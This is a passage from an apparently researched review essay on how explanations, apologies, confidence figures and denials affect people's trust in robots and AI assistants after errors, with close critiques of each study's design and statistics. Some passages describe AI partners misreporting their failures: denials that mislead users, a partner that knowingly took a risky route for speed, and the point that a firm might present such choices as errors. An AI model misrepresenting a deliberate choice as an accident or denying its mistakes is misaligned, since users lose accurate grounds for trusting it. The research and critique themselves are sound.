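Some of the 28% of decisions scored as wrong in the group without explanations may reflect reasonable caution, because the scoring counted wearing gear in a safe building as a mistake. A participant who knew that the robot sometimes missed gunmen, but couldn't tell when, would have been sensible to wear the gear everywhere, and would have scored badly for it. Caution can't explain all of these errors, though, since this group completed barely half its missions.

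### Did trust become calibrated as well?

Without explanations, participants whose robot was never wrong rated its ability 2.08 points higher on the questionnaire than participants whose robot was wrong one time in six. With confidence statements, the gap shrank to 0.03 points.

If trust should match the accuracy of the recommendations, it failed to do so when the robot stated its confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem problematic, but suggest that the faulty robot may have earned more trust because its explanations made it more useful. This is plausible. Of two robots that are wrong equally often, one that reports "safe" with unusually low confidence before most of its errors is a better partner than one that reports "safe" the same way every time. Participants may have been rating the whole message, including the warning. If so, a trust score of 6.15 doesn't show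 whether a participant would still follow the robot safely without the confidence figure.

Across all participants, trust had a correlation of 0.43 with the share of the robot's recommendations that people followed, so it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in that share. Trust was more closely correlated, at 0.71, with how well people felt they understood the robot. Participants who got confidence statements from the faulty robot rated their understanding of its decision-making at 5.51 out of 7, against 3.66 without them, even though they could not have learned from a confidence percentage how the robot worked or that its camera was the broken part. Wang and colleagues call this concerning, because a person who doesn't know which part is at fault can't repair it.

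An explanation that didn't help participants choose also failed to raise their trust. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes an additional version of the robot from the same project. The robot's software used a POMDP, a mathematical model for choosing actions under uncertainty. The averages for the other versions are the same in both papers, so this paper is a fuller account of largely the same experiment rather than a replication.

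The additional version listed readings from the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. A participant might work out from a few bad experiences that the camera was unreliable, but still could not tell whether gunmen were in the next building when that camera reported "no gunmen detected". Trust in the faulty robot was 4.28 with this explanation and 4.31 with none. Participants completed 43.0% of their missions, compared with 52.2% without an explanation, and the formula above suggests that they went along with 59% of the robot's errors.

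Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations raised trust only where they helped people decide. This fits their own data but not the soldier-spotting studies, where an explanation raised trust despite having no obvious use for single decisions. The difference may lie in what the explanations contained. The students in the soldier-spotting studies learned why their aid could make mistakes, so its errors did not greatly surprise them. The two-sensor explanation gave no such warning and repeated the camera's false reading, so a participant who then met a gunman had been misled by both the recommendation and the reason for it.

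### The robot that never failed

For several reasons, the lower half of the robot results does not prove that explanations are worthless for reliable systems.

Part of the difference between the two robots may be a ceiling effect. Trust in the perfect robot was already 6.39 out of 7 without an explanation, so it could rise by at most 0.61 points. The confidence statement raised trust in the faulty robot by 1.84 points, an increase that the scale made impossible for the perfect robot. Correct decisions were similarly limited, since they could rise by at most 6.6 percentage points with the perfect robot but rose by 20 with the faulty one.

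Small groups made it harder still to find an effect. Among participants who worked with the perfect robot, 30 received no explanation and 21 received sensor readings. With groups of that size, a difference must be about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The share of missions completed rose from 77.4% to 94.7% with the confidence statement. A gain of 17 points would matter a great deal in practice, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance.

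Wang and colleagues also assembled the groups in a way that weakens the results for both robots. They first tested the two-sensor explanation against no explanation. When it made almost no difference, they wrote the two better explanations and tried them on a second batch of people, so the groups with and without useful explanations joined at different times. They left out 18 of 220 people whose data were incomplete, and all 18 had been in groups that received explanations. If people who found the messages tiresome were more likely to quit, leaving them out would make explanations look better than they are. These problems probably don't account for the jump from 52% to 97% of missions, but they could matter for the smaller differences.

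For the question of recovery, the most serious limitation is that the results don't show how trust changes after a failure. The reliable robot never failed, so the groups that worked with it show only the effect of explanations when there are no errors. The faulty robot failed about four times in 24 buildings, but the published trust figures are averages over all three missions, so they don't show how far trust fell after an error or whether it recovered.

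### Explanations that reveal doubt

Participants followed the perfect robot 87.8% of the time when it stated its confidence and 93.4% when it didn't, although the difference was not statistically significant. That robot was always right, so participants were wrong whenever they didn't follow it. Seeing "78% confident" beside a correct recommendation gives a person a reason to override it.

A large controlled experiment with two other applications, one that responded to the user's location and one that responded to sound, showed this pattern more clearly. Explanations improved people's impressions of an application that was highly certain of its actions, but harmed impressions of one that behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty.

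A worse impression of an application that reports low confidence can be accurate, so it is not necessarily a reason to hide uncertainty. An application that is 55% sure and turns out to be right has been lucky, and a user who comes away with doubts about it will be better prepared for the next case. The worse impression is harmful only if the application is right far more often than its stated confidence suggests. The robot's confidence figures helped because they fell when it was wrong. Figures that fall equally often for right and wrong answers would make users hesitate more without helping them choose when to do so.

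An explanation can also make an unreliable system harder to recognise. Thirty drivers in a simulator used a car that drove itself most of the time and occasionally asked them to take over. A small humanoid robot in the car told them what was happening and gave the reason either straight away or only when asked. The robot's information was always accurate for half the drivers and wrong about a third of the time for the other half. When the robot gave the reason straight away, the two groups agreed to take over equally often. When drivers had to ask, those with the inaccurate robot agreed less often. The experimenters concluded that the automatic reasons had kept drivers from noticing how unreliable the robot was.

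The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The drivers refused only nine of 240 requests, so the result depends on a few decisions. Every driver got automatic reasons on the first drive and reasons on request on the second, and may simply have learned to doubt the inaccurate robot by then. The simulator avoided a crash even if the driver ignored the request. Trust questionnaires showed no significant effect of accuracy or of the way the robot gave its reasons.

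The clearer result was that drivers with the inaccurate robot were slower to take control, averaging 2.45 seconds compared with 1.54 seconds for drivers with the accurate one. The experimenters think the slower group needed extra time to check the road for themselves. An important difference from the scout robot is that the information given in the car was itself unreliable, including the reasons, so these drivers received false explanations rather than honest explanations of a fallible system.

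### Watching a robot make a mistake

In the experiments described so far, explanations either accompanied every output or came before the task. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) comes closer to the situation after a failure. Participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers cross a training course with a small ground robot, while also looking for targets in the surroundings. The soldiers always responded correctly, but in some trials the robot misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing. Each participant saw robots with both levels of reliability and both levels of what the researchers call transparency, or how much of its reasoning a robot displays.

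Reliability had a stronger influence than explanation. Robot errors had what Wright and colleagues call "a profound and lasting effect" on how reliable participants expected the robot to be. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), an account of the same research, participants who had seen an error kept rating the robot as less reliable even if it made no more errors. Their ratings slowly improved as the robot went longer without an error, but for the rest of the trials they remained less confident in their ratings than participants who never saw an error.

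A user's rating of an AI's reliability is different from their confidence in that rating. After an error, a worker could come to believe again that a contract assistant is right 99% of the time, yet feel much less sure of that figure than before. The worker might then check more contracts than the estimate alone would suggest, which is reasonable if the error exposed how little was known about the assistant.

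More transparency did not prevent the damage caused by the robot's unreliability. It raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Army Research Laboratory researchers took this as a sign that detailed reasoning might reduce the effects of unreliability for some tasks. Transparency did not affect how many targets participants spotted, their workload or their awareness of the situation.

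This is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears, because every group received them. All the robots displayed their actions, the reasons for them and the outcome they expected, and the more transparent version added the logic behind its decisions. If the basic version already contained whatever was useful, the extra logic had little to add. The robots also displayed their reasoning as they acted, so they could not explain a mistake they had not yet detected.

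Participants were also observers whose own success did not depend on following the robot, so the experiment measured their opinions of it rather than their reliance on it. Each person saw several robots and could easily compare the others with the reliable ones, whereas most office workers have only one assistant and can't make that comparison.

### When the output is disappointing

People also lose trust in a system when its output is worse than they had hoped, whether or not it is wrong. Kizilcec studied this in *How Much Information?* (2016), using a large online course where students graded each other's essays and software adjusted the grades to account for differences in graders' harshness and accuracy.

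The idea came from a real class in which students were upset that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when the instructor published both the original and the corrected grades.

Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to receive one of three messages about their own essay. The shortest gave the final grade and described it as the grade from their peers. The medium message explained that the software had adjusted the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy. The longest added the individual grades and how the software had changed them. Learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if the final grade was more than two points below the one they gave themselves. The trust score, from 0 to 6, combined questions about understanding, fairness,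 accuracy and trust in the other graders.

| Message | Trust, disappointed learners | Trust, other learners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

Explaining the procedure closed the gap in trust, but adding the individual grades reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the grades may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the result they disliked. Learners who got roughly what they expected showed no reliable difference in trust between the messages, probably because they had little reason to read the messages closely.

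The pattern supports the idea that people pay attention to explanations mainly after a bad surprise. But the closed gap overstates how much trust improved, because only 0.70 of the 1.18 points by which it shrank came from higher trust among disappointed learners. The other 0.48 came from lower trust among the rest, and some of that drop is probably due to chance.

A disappointed learner had not necessarily met a failure, either, since the peer grade may have been right and the learner too generous. Kizilcec also could not assign disappointment at random, and learners who overrate their essays may differ from others in what they trust. Most importantly, every learner dealt with the same grading system, so there is no worse version to compare it with and no way to tell whether the recovered trust was warranted. The medium message presented the adjustment as a correction for unfairness, and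 it might have been just as reassuring if the adjustment had made the grades worse.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports a small experiment in which participants reviewed loan applications with advice from two AI models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Each participant worked with both models and received one kind of explanation, or none. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of the most important factors, 3.87 with more context and 4.22 when participants could question the model.

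The design is well suited to separating calibration from reassurance, but the experiment had only 15 participants, about four for each kind of explanation. Detecting a medium-sized difference between four groups would take well over a hundred. Sunny gives average trust for each explanation but not for each model, so we can't tell whether trust in the poor model rose as much as trust in the good one. Sunny does report that participants accepted the poor model more readily when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. If a larger sample confirmed this, the result would resemble the one for the soldier-spotting aid.

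### A very reliable system that fails once

In these experiments, explanations improved decisions when they helped people tell an unreliable system's right outputs from its wrong ones. Explanations that did not help in this way sometimes raised trust anyway, as in the soldier-spotting studies, and sometimes had no effect, as with the two-sensor message.

These experiments provide much less evidence about systems that are right almost all the time. The faulty scout robot was right at 83% of buildings, the poor loan model in 65% of cases and the good one in 90%, while the perfect scout never made an error. Users of an assistant that is right 99.9% of the time would have a long run of successes and then one failure, which is unlike the experience of using any of these systems.

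That experience is hard to recreate in an experiment of typical length. After 24 correct recommendations in a row, the error rate could still be as high as about 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even participants who worked with the perfect scout had therefore seen too little to know that it was much better than the faulty one, which makes their occasional refusals to follow it look more reasonable. If the robot had been right 99% of the time, only about one participant in five would have seen any error in 24 buildings, and at 99.9% only about one in 40.

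An experimenter can get around this by planting the error. For example, participants might process 100 contracts with an assistant that is right every time, then see it miss an amendment in contract 101. Half would learn why it went wrong, and half would learn only that the date was wrong. Two other groups would do the same with an assistant that had already made ten scattered errors. Trust ratings just before and just after the failure would show the fall and the recovery separately. More importantly, the experimenter would later measure how often participants check the assistant's work on contracts with and without amendments. A useful explanation should make them check the contracts with amendments more often, but not the others.

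The squad experiment had some of these elements. Participants saw a robot err and then perform well again, but every group received explanations, and participants' reliance on the robot had no consequences. Researchers who study apologies and other repair messages start from a failure, but they often fix the system's reliability in advance.

Such an experiment would need far more people than the ones described here, because each participant gives only one yes-or-no result: whether they catch the error planted in a later contract. If the explanation raised the share of people who catch it from 30% to 50%, an experimenter would need about 90 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, while the largest group in the scout experiment had 31. Showing that the explanation helps 20 percentage points more with the very reliable assistant than with the less reliable one would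 take roughly 180 people in each of the four groups, or more than 700 in all.

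## Experiments on explaining a single failure

In most experiments on trust repair, participants work with a chatbot or robot that performs properly for a while and then makes a scripted mistake. Researchers then randomly assign them to see an apology, an explanation, some other message, or nothing. Afterwards, participants rate their trust in the system, and in some experiments they also decide whether to keep using it. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) traces the first research on systems that try to repair trust in themselves to about 2015, with a surge of experiments since then.

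These experiments need participants who get no explanation or apology after the error, because trust often recovers without either. Suppose trust falls from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale after an error, then rises to 4.5 after an apology and a few more correct results. If trust also rises to 4.3 among people who got no apology, the apology added 0.2 points rather than 1.5.

Comparing different messages can also help show why a repair works. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) sets out the usual theory, in which apologies encourage forgiveness, explanations inform the user, and denials misinform the user, since they rely largely on inaccurate information. If explanations do inform people, they should change how people use the system as well as how they rate it.

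### Shopping chatbots

In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people use a customer service chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood the customer or failed to understand them at all. It then either made no attempt at repair or gave one of four responses. Two of these, an apology and a question, imitated human manners. The other two, a local explanation and a set of "counterfactual options", came from research on explainable AI.

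The sample messages in the table come from an illustration that the researchers' university published with a summary of their second experiment, which used the same four strategies. The last column gives the results of the first experiment.

| Response | Sample message | Trust compared with no repair |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I apologize for my mistake. You're right." | Significantly higher |
| Asking questions | "Could you please point out where I made an error?" | No significant difference |
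| Local explanation | Word scores: Jeans +0.78, Missing +0.65, Cap −0.13 | Significantly higher |
| Counterfactual options | Three buttons: Option A, Option B, Option C | Significantly higher |

Konopka and Wiesche found no significant difference in trust between the human-like and the explanatory responses overall. If they divided participants evenly, each side of that comparison had about 140 people. An experiment of that size will often miss a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation, so the two kinds of response may still differ slightly. Repairs that the chatbot carried out alone were more effective than those that needed the customer's help, which is consistent with the poor result for asking questions. Customers who have just encountered an error may not want to help diagnose it.

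The second experiment, with 261 participants, also recorded whether people kept using the chatbot. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, the human-like and explanatory responses again restored stated trust about equally, but significantly more people kept using the chatbot after the explanatory ones. A trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference.

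One plausible reason is that the explanatory responses helped customers finish their task. Suppose a customer wrote that a cap was missing from an order of jeans, and the chatbot began a search for missing jeans. The word scores would show that "jeans" had the most influence, so the customer could leave that word out and try again. Clicking a button with the right option would be even quicker. With only an apology, the customer would still have to guess what went wrong.

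This would mean the buttons repair the service as much as they explain the failure. Benner, Janson and Tan (2025), in *Less is More or More is Better?*, separated the two by comparing an explanation-focused message with an action-focused one after a chatbot breakdown. They found significant benefits from the action-focused message. People also seem to value some control for its own sake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

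Getting more customers to keep using the chatbot is an improvement only if it then handles most requests correctly. If it keeps confusing caps with jeans, the customers who left after the apology made the better decision.

### A null result with trivia questions

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared three ways to restore trust after a language model's error and found that trust recovered about equally well with each. The 68 participants saw a model's answers to 20 general trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. Each participant got confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a chance to give feedback. Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered, quickly at first and more slowly later.

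An experiment with about 23 people per group can rule out only large differences. If two groups had the same average recovery, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would extend about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction. The true difference between two groups would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers can detect somewhat smaller differences by using repeated ratings from each person, but they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for one of the methods.

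Because everyone in the experiment got one of the three methods, the result can't show whether the methods all helped equally or didn't help at all. Recovery without any of them would have looked much the same. A participant who starts with no view of the model and uses the estimate from the contract example, (failures + 1) / (uses + 2), would put the chance of another error at 2/5, or 40%, after the wrong third answer. One more correct answer lowers the estimate to 33%, and by the end of the 20 questions it is 9%. The last correct answer lowers it by less than half a percentage point. Even without an explanation, this participant's trust would recover quickly at first and then more slowly.

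Participants seem to have followed this kind of evidence. Their ratings of the answers' reliability predicted their overall trust, although some described a lasting distrust despite the model's later accuracy. The researchers warn that early errors may permanently damage users' trust calibration. That may be true, but every participant saw the error on the third question, so we cannot compare early errors with late ones. A mistake on question three also gives a user far more reason for doubt than a mistake on contract 301, because the user has seen only two successes before it.

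The capability explanation would have been of limited use for unrelated trivia questions anyway, unless it named a kind of question the model gets wrong.

### Does the same error cost a machine more trust than a person?

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. People in their experiments avoided an algorithm more readily than a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistakes, even when the algorithm had forecast better. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take a machine's mistake as a sign that it is fundamentally inadequate, while they attribute a person's mistake to circumstances. If so, a machine should lose more trust than a person after one failure, and a good explanation should be especially valuable to its users.

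Han and Ko (2025) tested this in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* with South Korean adults who had invested in funds. In the first experiment, 189 participants read identical recommendations from either certified experts or an AI adviser. Before any error, they trusted the AI more, rating it 4.79 out of 7, compared with 4.44 for the experts.

A second experiment, with 294 people, had three rounds. Everybody got good advice in the first. In the second, some participants learned that the fund their adviser had recommended had lost money. Half of these participants then read an explanation that cited causes such as a decline in the biotech sector and global interest rates, and included advice to diversify. The loss lowered trust in the second round by about 0.95 points compared with accurate advice. This drop did not differ significantly between human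 and AI advisers, so the comparison does not support Han and Ko's description of trust in AI as unusually sensitive to errors.

| Advice in round 2 | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Wrong, followed by an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, with no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

By the third round, people who had read an explanation trusted their adviser only 0.02 points more than people who had not. With 97 people in each group, the true difference could be up to about 0.3 points in either direction, but a large lasting benefit is unlikely.

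Han and Ko nevertheless conclude that explanations aided recovery, because the two groups' trust followed significantly different paths over the three rounds. The groups started and finished at almost the same level, so most of that difference must come from the second round. The explanation came after participants had given their round 2 ratings and before round 3. With that timing, the group about to read it had already lost more trust than the other group, which must be due to chance, and so had more to regain. If that group in fact read the explanation before giving those ratings, the explanation reduced the loss of trust, but the other group caught up one round later. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence that the explanation left people with more trust in the end.

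In a later conference abstract, Han and Ko (2026) report that explanations repaired 79% to 92% of the initial damage to trust, satisfaction and willingness to rely on the adviser. They suggest that financial firms aim to repair at least 80%. But in the 2025 figures, people who got no explanation ended up with almost as much trust as those who got one. A firm could also reach the target without improving its advice.

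The explanation gave participants little help in judging the next recommendation. It covered why the fund had lost money, but a fund can lose money even after sound advice. To change how much they relied on the adviser, participants would have needed to know whether it had overlooked something it should have considered. They also had no money at stake, and the experiment measured their intention to keep using the adviser rather than their actual use of it.

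In another online experiment, participants in Germany assessed groups of job applicants that either a human colleague or an automated system had preselected. In rounds 5 to 8 of 12, most of the preselected applicants were men, and before round 9 participants received an excuse for the imbalance. At the start, participants trusted the automated system less than the human colleague. The biased selections then damaged trust in the system less than trust in the colleague, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. The excuse also restored less trust in the system than in the colleague.

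Low expectations may partly explain this, because people who never trusted a system much have less trust to lose. People may also think that a program can't intend to discriminate, or that a program's excuse is a poor guide to what it will do next. The sample makes it hard to generalise. The researchers analysed responses from 121 of the 211 participants, and nearly all of those 121 were psychology students. They excluded 74 people for misremembering whether the advice they received came from a human, or whether they had read a warning about possible mistakes. If people who paid less attention react differently to bias or excuses, the results don't apply to them.

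### Who reports the mistake, and when

Users often learn about an error from a source other than the system that made it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, studied whether this matters for a social chatbot, a program that people talk to for company. Their 120 participants chatted with a chatbot called "Drew" about their day and their favourite food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later a web page, an expert chatbot called "Dr. Kerry" or Drew itself corrected the claim.

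All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it had corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the web page. They also rated its expertise higher, at 5.52 compared with 4.72 and 4.78. These are medium-sized effects of about 0.6 standard deviations.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. That goes beyond their evidence, because participants rated Drew only once, at the end, and every group received a correction. Self-correction may have preserved trust that the other two methods reduced, or it may have raised trust above its level before the error. A rating before the false claim, and a group that never learned it was false, would help distinguish these possibilities.

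Drew explained why the claim about spinach was wrong but not why it had made the claim, and participants supplied their own explanations. Some took the correction as a sign of honesty, and one said that Drew had believed the statement but was willing to check it. But the researchers had written both the false claim and its correction. A real chatbot that catches its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't, since fewer of its errors will reach the user uncorrected. However, a user can't tell from a single correction how many errors the chatbot misses, and a fluent correction could leave people too confident in the chatbot's other statements.

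In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a language model. They trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust. Early attempts tended to be more effective.

Some of the extra trust after early repair could come from having less work to redo. A builder who learns about a wrong instruction straight away has one brick to move, but ten steps later may have to take apart half a car. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), the robot explains itself even earlier, while it is still departing from what the person expected. Klein and colleagues regard communication about failures as important for calibrating trust, but higher average trust is not evidence of calibration.

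### Apologies, explanations and blame

An apology can include an explanation. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of chatbot apology. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry", the empathic one focused on the harm and on regret, and the explanatory one described how the error happened. The chatbot then fixed the error in the same way each time, so only the apology differed.

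The 162 participants read about a fictional user, Alice, and chose between pairs of apologies for a chatbot's three errors. In one story, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked solving problems and working in teams. In another, it cited an article that did not exist. In the third, it gave the wrong time for a reservation, apparently because of a time zone mix-up.

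Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies, but not for every error. They had no clear preference among the apologies for the invented article, although they considered that error serious. For the biased career advice, they favoured the empathic apology because it acknowledged how Alice might feel, although the explanatory apology would have told her more about what to expect from the chatbot. It attributed the advice to stereotypes in the training data, which would give Alice a reason to be wary of the chatbot's other career suggestions.

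Participants gave preferences about somebody else's conversation. They did not rate their trust in the chatbot before and after an error or decide whether to use it again. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves and made every repair succeed. A real chatbot may give a false reason or follow its apology with another wrong answer, and people might then prefer a shorter apology.

Experimenters have also varied who takes the blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants considered AI agents that sincerely accepted blame more intelligent, likeable and effective at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. In Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 people played a five-round investment game with advice from an AI agent. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, a human-like agent restored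 trust better by blaming itself, while a machine-like agent did so by blaming outside circumstances.

A full denial may also have drawbacks. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) compared denial with apology and compensation in a robot experiment. Denial made people more uncomfortable than either alternative, whether the robot had failed through incompetence or through a lack of integrity.

These findings don't show that accepting blame is more accurate than shifting it. If someone in the office had left the amendment out of the file, "I made a mistake" would be false coming from the assistant, and would lead the worker to distrust the assistant instead of the file. Participants in these experiments usually can't check who was at fault, so their reactions mostly show which messages sound acceptable from a machine.

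### What the explanation reveals

An honest explanation can reassure people or alarm them, depending on the cause it reveals. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, kept the harm the same and varied the cause. Participants carried out a simulated military mission with a virtual human or robot partner that led the way and warned of danger. After the pair ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

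Participants rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity several times during the task. All three ratings recovered when the partner admitted that it had missed the threat, but only the ability rating recovered when it explained that it had chosen the risky route. The results were the same for the human and the robot, so this experiment too found no special penalty for machines.

It may seem strange that admitting a missed threat would restore a partner's reputation for ability, since the explanation confirmed that its detection had failed and gave no information about how often that would happen. Some of the recovery may have come with time, because everybody heard one of the two explanations and no group went without one. But if the explanation caused the recovery, it worked much like the reason given to students in the soldier-spotting experiments of Dzindolet and colleagues,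 which made them trust a poor aid too much.

The choice explanation repaired less trust but arguably gave people a better-calibrated view of the partner. A partner who knowingly took a risk had seen it, so people had reason to restore their rating of its ability. They also had reason to keep doubting its benevolence, because a partner who puts speed before their safety once will probably do so again. In the contract example, "I missed the amendment" describes an error, while "I skipped the pages after the signatures to return your results faster" describes a choice. The second message would annoy the worker more, but it would better help them predict how the AI will handle contract 302. A company that judged explanations by how much trust they restored would have reason to present such choices as errors.

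People may also lose trust in a system that has not failed but does something they did not expect. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, trained 82 participants to expect a robot to carry out a mission in a certain way, and then had it leave the planned path. For half of the participants, the robot explained what it was doing and why. Trust stayed steady in that group but fell in the group that got no explanation. The explanations did not make participants feel they were working harder.

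The robot's detour turned out better than the original plan for some participants and worse for others. The outcome affected trust, but explaining the detour supported trust about equally whether it ended well or badly. The explanation may merely have reassured people, though their response could also be reasonable, because a sensible decision can have a bad result and one mission is not enough to judge the robot by. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large difference in the explanation's effect between good and bad outcomes.

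### The average effect in 22 robot studies

Researchers have disagreed about whether trust repair works at all. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three robot studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. Their 2025 meta-analysis pooled the results of 22 studies of human-robot interaction, with 3,763 participants, and compared each attempt at repair with no repair.

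Apologies and explanations worked better than the other strategies. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood describes it as "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Esterwood thinks researchers need to change direction.

A small effect would also help explain why the earlier studies disagreed. If a repair message raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional benchmark for a small effect, that is a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale like the one in Han and Ko's experiment, where the standard deviation was about 1. The studies in the meta-analysis had 171 participants on average. An experiment that divided that many people equally between repair and no repair would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect, and it would need nearly 400 people in each group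 for an 80% chance. Most experiments would therefore find no significant effect, while a minority would find that repair works.

Those successful experiments would also exaggerate the benefit. With 171 people, a difference reaches statistical significance only if it is at least 0.3 standard deviations, which is 1.5 times the true effect in this example. A single experiment reporting that an apology or explanation worked well may therefore overstate the benefit. This includes the chatbot experiments, which the meta-analysis of robots did not cover.

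The average also combines explanations with different contents. A robot that truthfully says a loose cable caused its error and a technician has replaced it gives people a reason to trust it more, while a robot that truthfully says it can't see glass doors gives them a reason to trust it less around glass doors. In a meta-analysis of trust ratings, the second explanation counts as a failed repair, even if it stops someone from sending the robot into a glass door.

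## Experiments on trust over repeated use and repeated failures

Most people keep using a system for a while after it fails, and its later results may affect their trust more than any message about the failure. To track changes in trust, researchers ask people to rate it repeatedly as they work, instead of once at the end.

Trust usually rises slowly and falls quickly. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Alhaji and colleagues in which trust in an industrial robot grew gradually while the robot worked well and dropped more sharply after each mistake. A careful user would show the same pattern without overreacting. By the formula from the contract example, a user who has seen ten correct results and no errors puts the risk of error at 8.3%. Another correct result lowers the estimate to 7.7%, while an error raises it to 15.4%, a change eleven times as large.

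### When reliability changes gradually

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify dominant colours with the help of automated recommendations. Over 300 trials, the recommendations improved from 50% to 100% reliability for one group and deteriorated from 100% to 50% for another. Trust in the deteriorating system started high and appropriately declined, but trust in the improving system also declined.

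Remembering old errors can't by itself explain why participants lost trust in the improving system. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a later experiment of the same kind, reliability changed by 10 percentage points every 50 trials. If the original experiment followed a similar schedule, the improving system's overall reliability rose from 50% after the first 50 trials to 75% after all 300. Even someone who gave old errors as much weight as new ones should have gained trust after the first block. Participants may have started out expecting much better than 50% and been slow to lower that expectation, or they may have stopped looking for improvement.

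In a second experiment, the system improved from 70% to 100%, and this time trust rose. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found that trust tended to rise when accuracy was above about 70% and fall when it was below. Rittenberg and colleagues advise people to start using automation only when it is reliable enough. Their results are less worrying for a system that is right 99% of the time from the start, because its users don't have a long run of early errors to get over.

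Reliability also influenced trust more when people were more confident in their own ability. This makes sense, since someone who can do the task alone can more easily tell when a recommendation is wrong.

Participants' performance in the original study also raised the possibility that they relied on the improving system more even as they said they trusted it less. A follow-up, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, therefore measured dependence directly.

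### An AI that gets worse and then better

Pareek and colleagues tested whether trust in an AI recovers when its accuracy does. Half of their 300 participants judged an AI's identifications of shapes, and the other half judged its identifications of animals. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its errors. It was right 80% of the time in the first round of ten items, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each round.

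In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. These are small drops for an AI that went from two errors in ten to eight in ten. Trust fell further after a single bad recommendation in Han and Ko's experiment with investors. The drops may have been smaller in Pareek and colleagues' experiment partly because participants could recognise only some of the errors. Half the items were familiar, such as rectangles or cats, but the rest were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor, and nobody told participants the right answers.

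Before the third round, four groups read a message from the AI: an apology, a denial, a promise or a notice that its model had been updated. A fifth group read nothing, and its trust recovered only partly as accuracy improved. The published comparisons between groups make it possible to estimate how each message changed final trust, relative to no message:

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
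| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update notice raised trust above what it had been after the first round. The apology came second, but its advantage over no message was less than twice the standard error on both tasks, so it could be due to chance. Denial did worst. Participants had seen the AI get common shapes and animals wrong, and some took the denial as an attempt to deceive them.

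The group without a message had good reason to recover only part of its trust. By the end, the AI had made 12 errors in 30 items. Someone who treated all 30 as one record would estimate a 41% risk of another error, up from 25% after the first round. Someone who believed the update notice could count only the last ten items and estimate 25% again. The notice could therefore justify a full recovery, but not more trust than at the start, because the "updated" AI was no more accurate than the original.

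The update notice was a claim about the AI's reliability and did not explain its errors. No group learned why the AI had become less accurate. Pareek and colleagues suggest that the notice may have hinted at a cause, such as a faulty algorithm or bad training data, but this would not help anyone predict which items the AI would get wrong.

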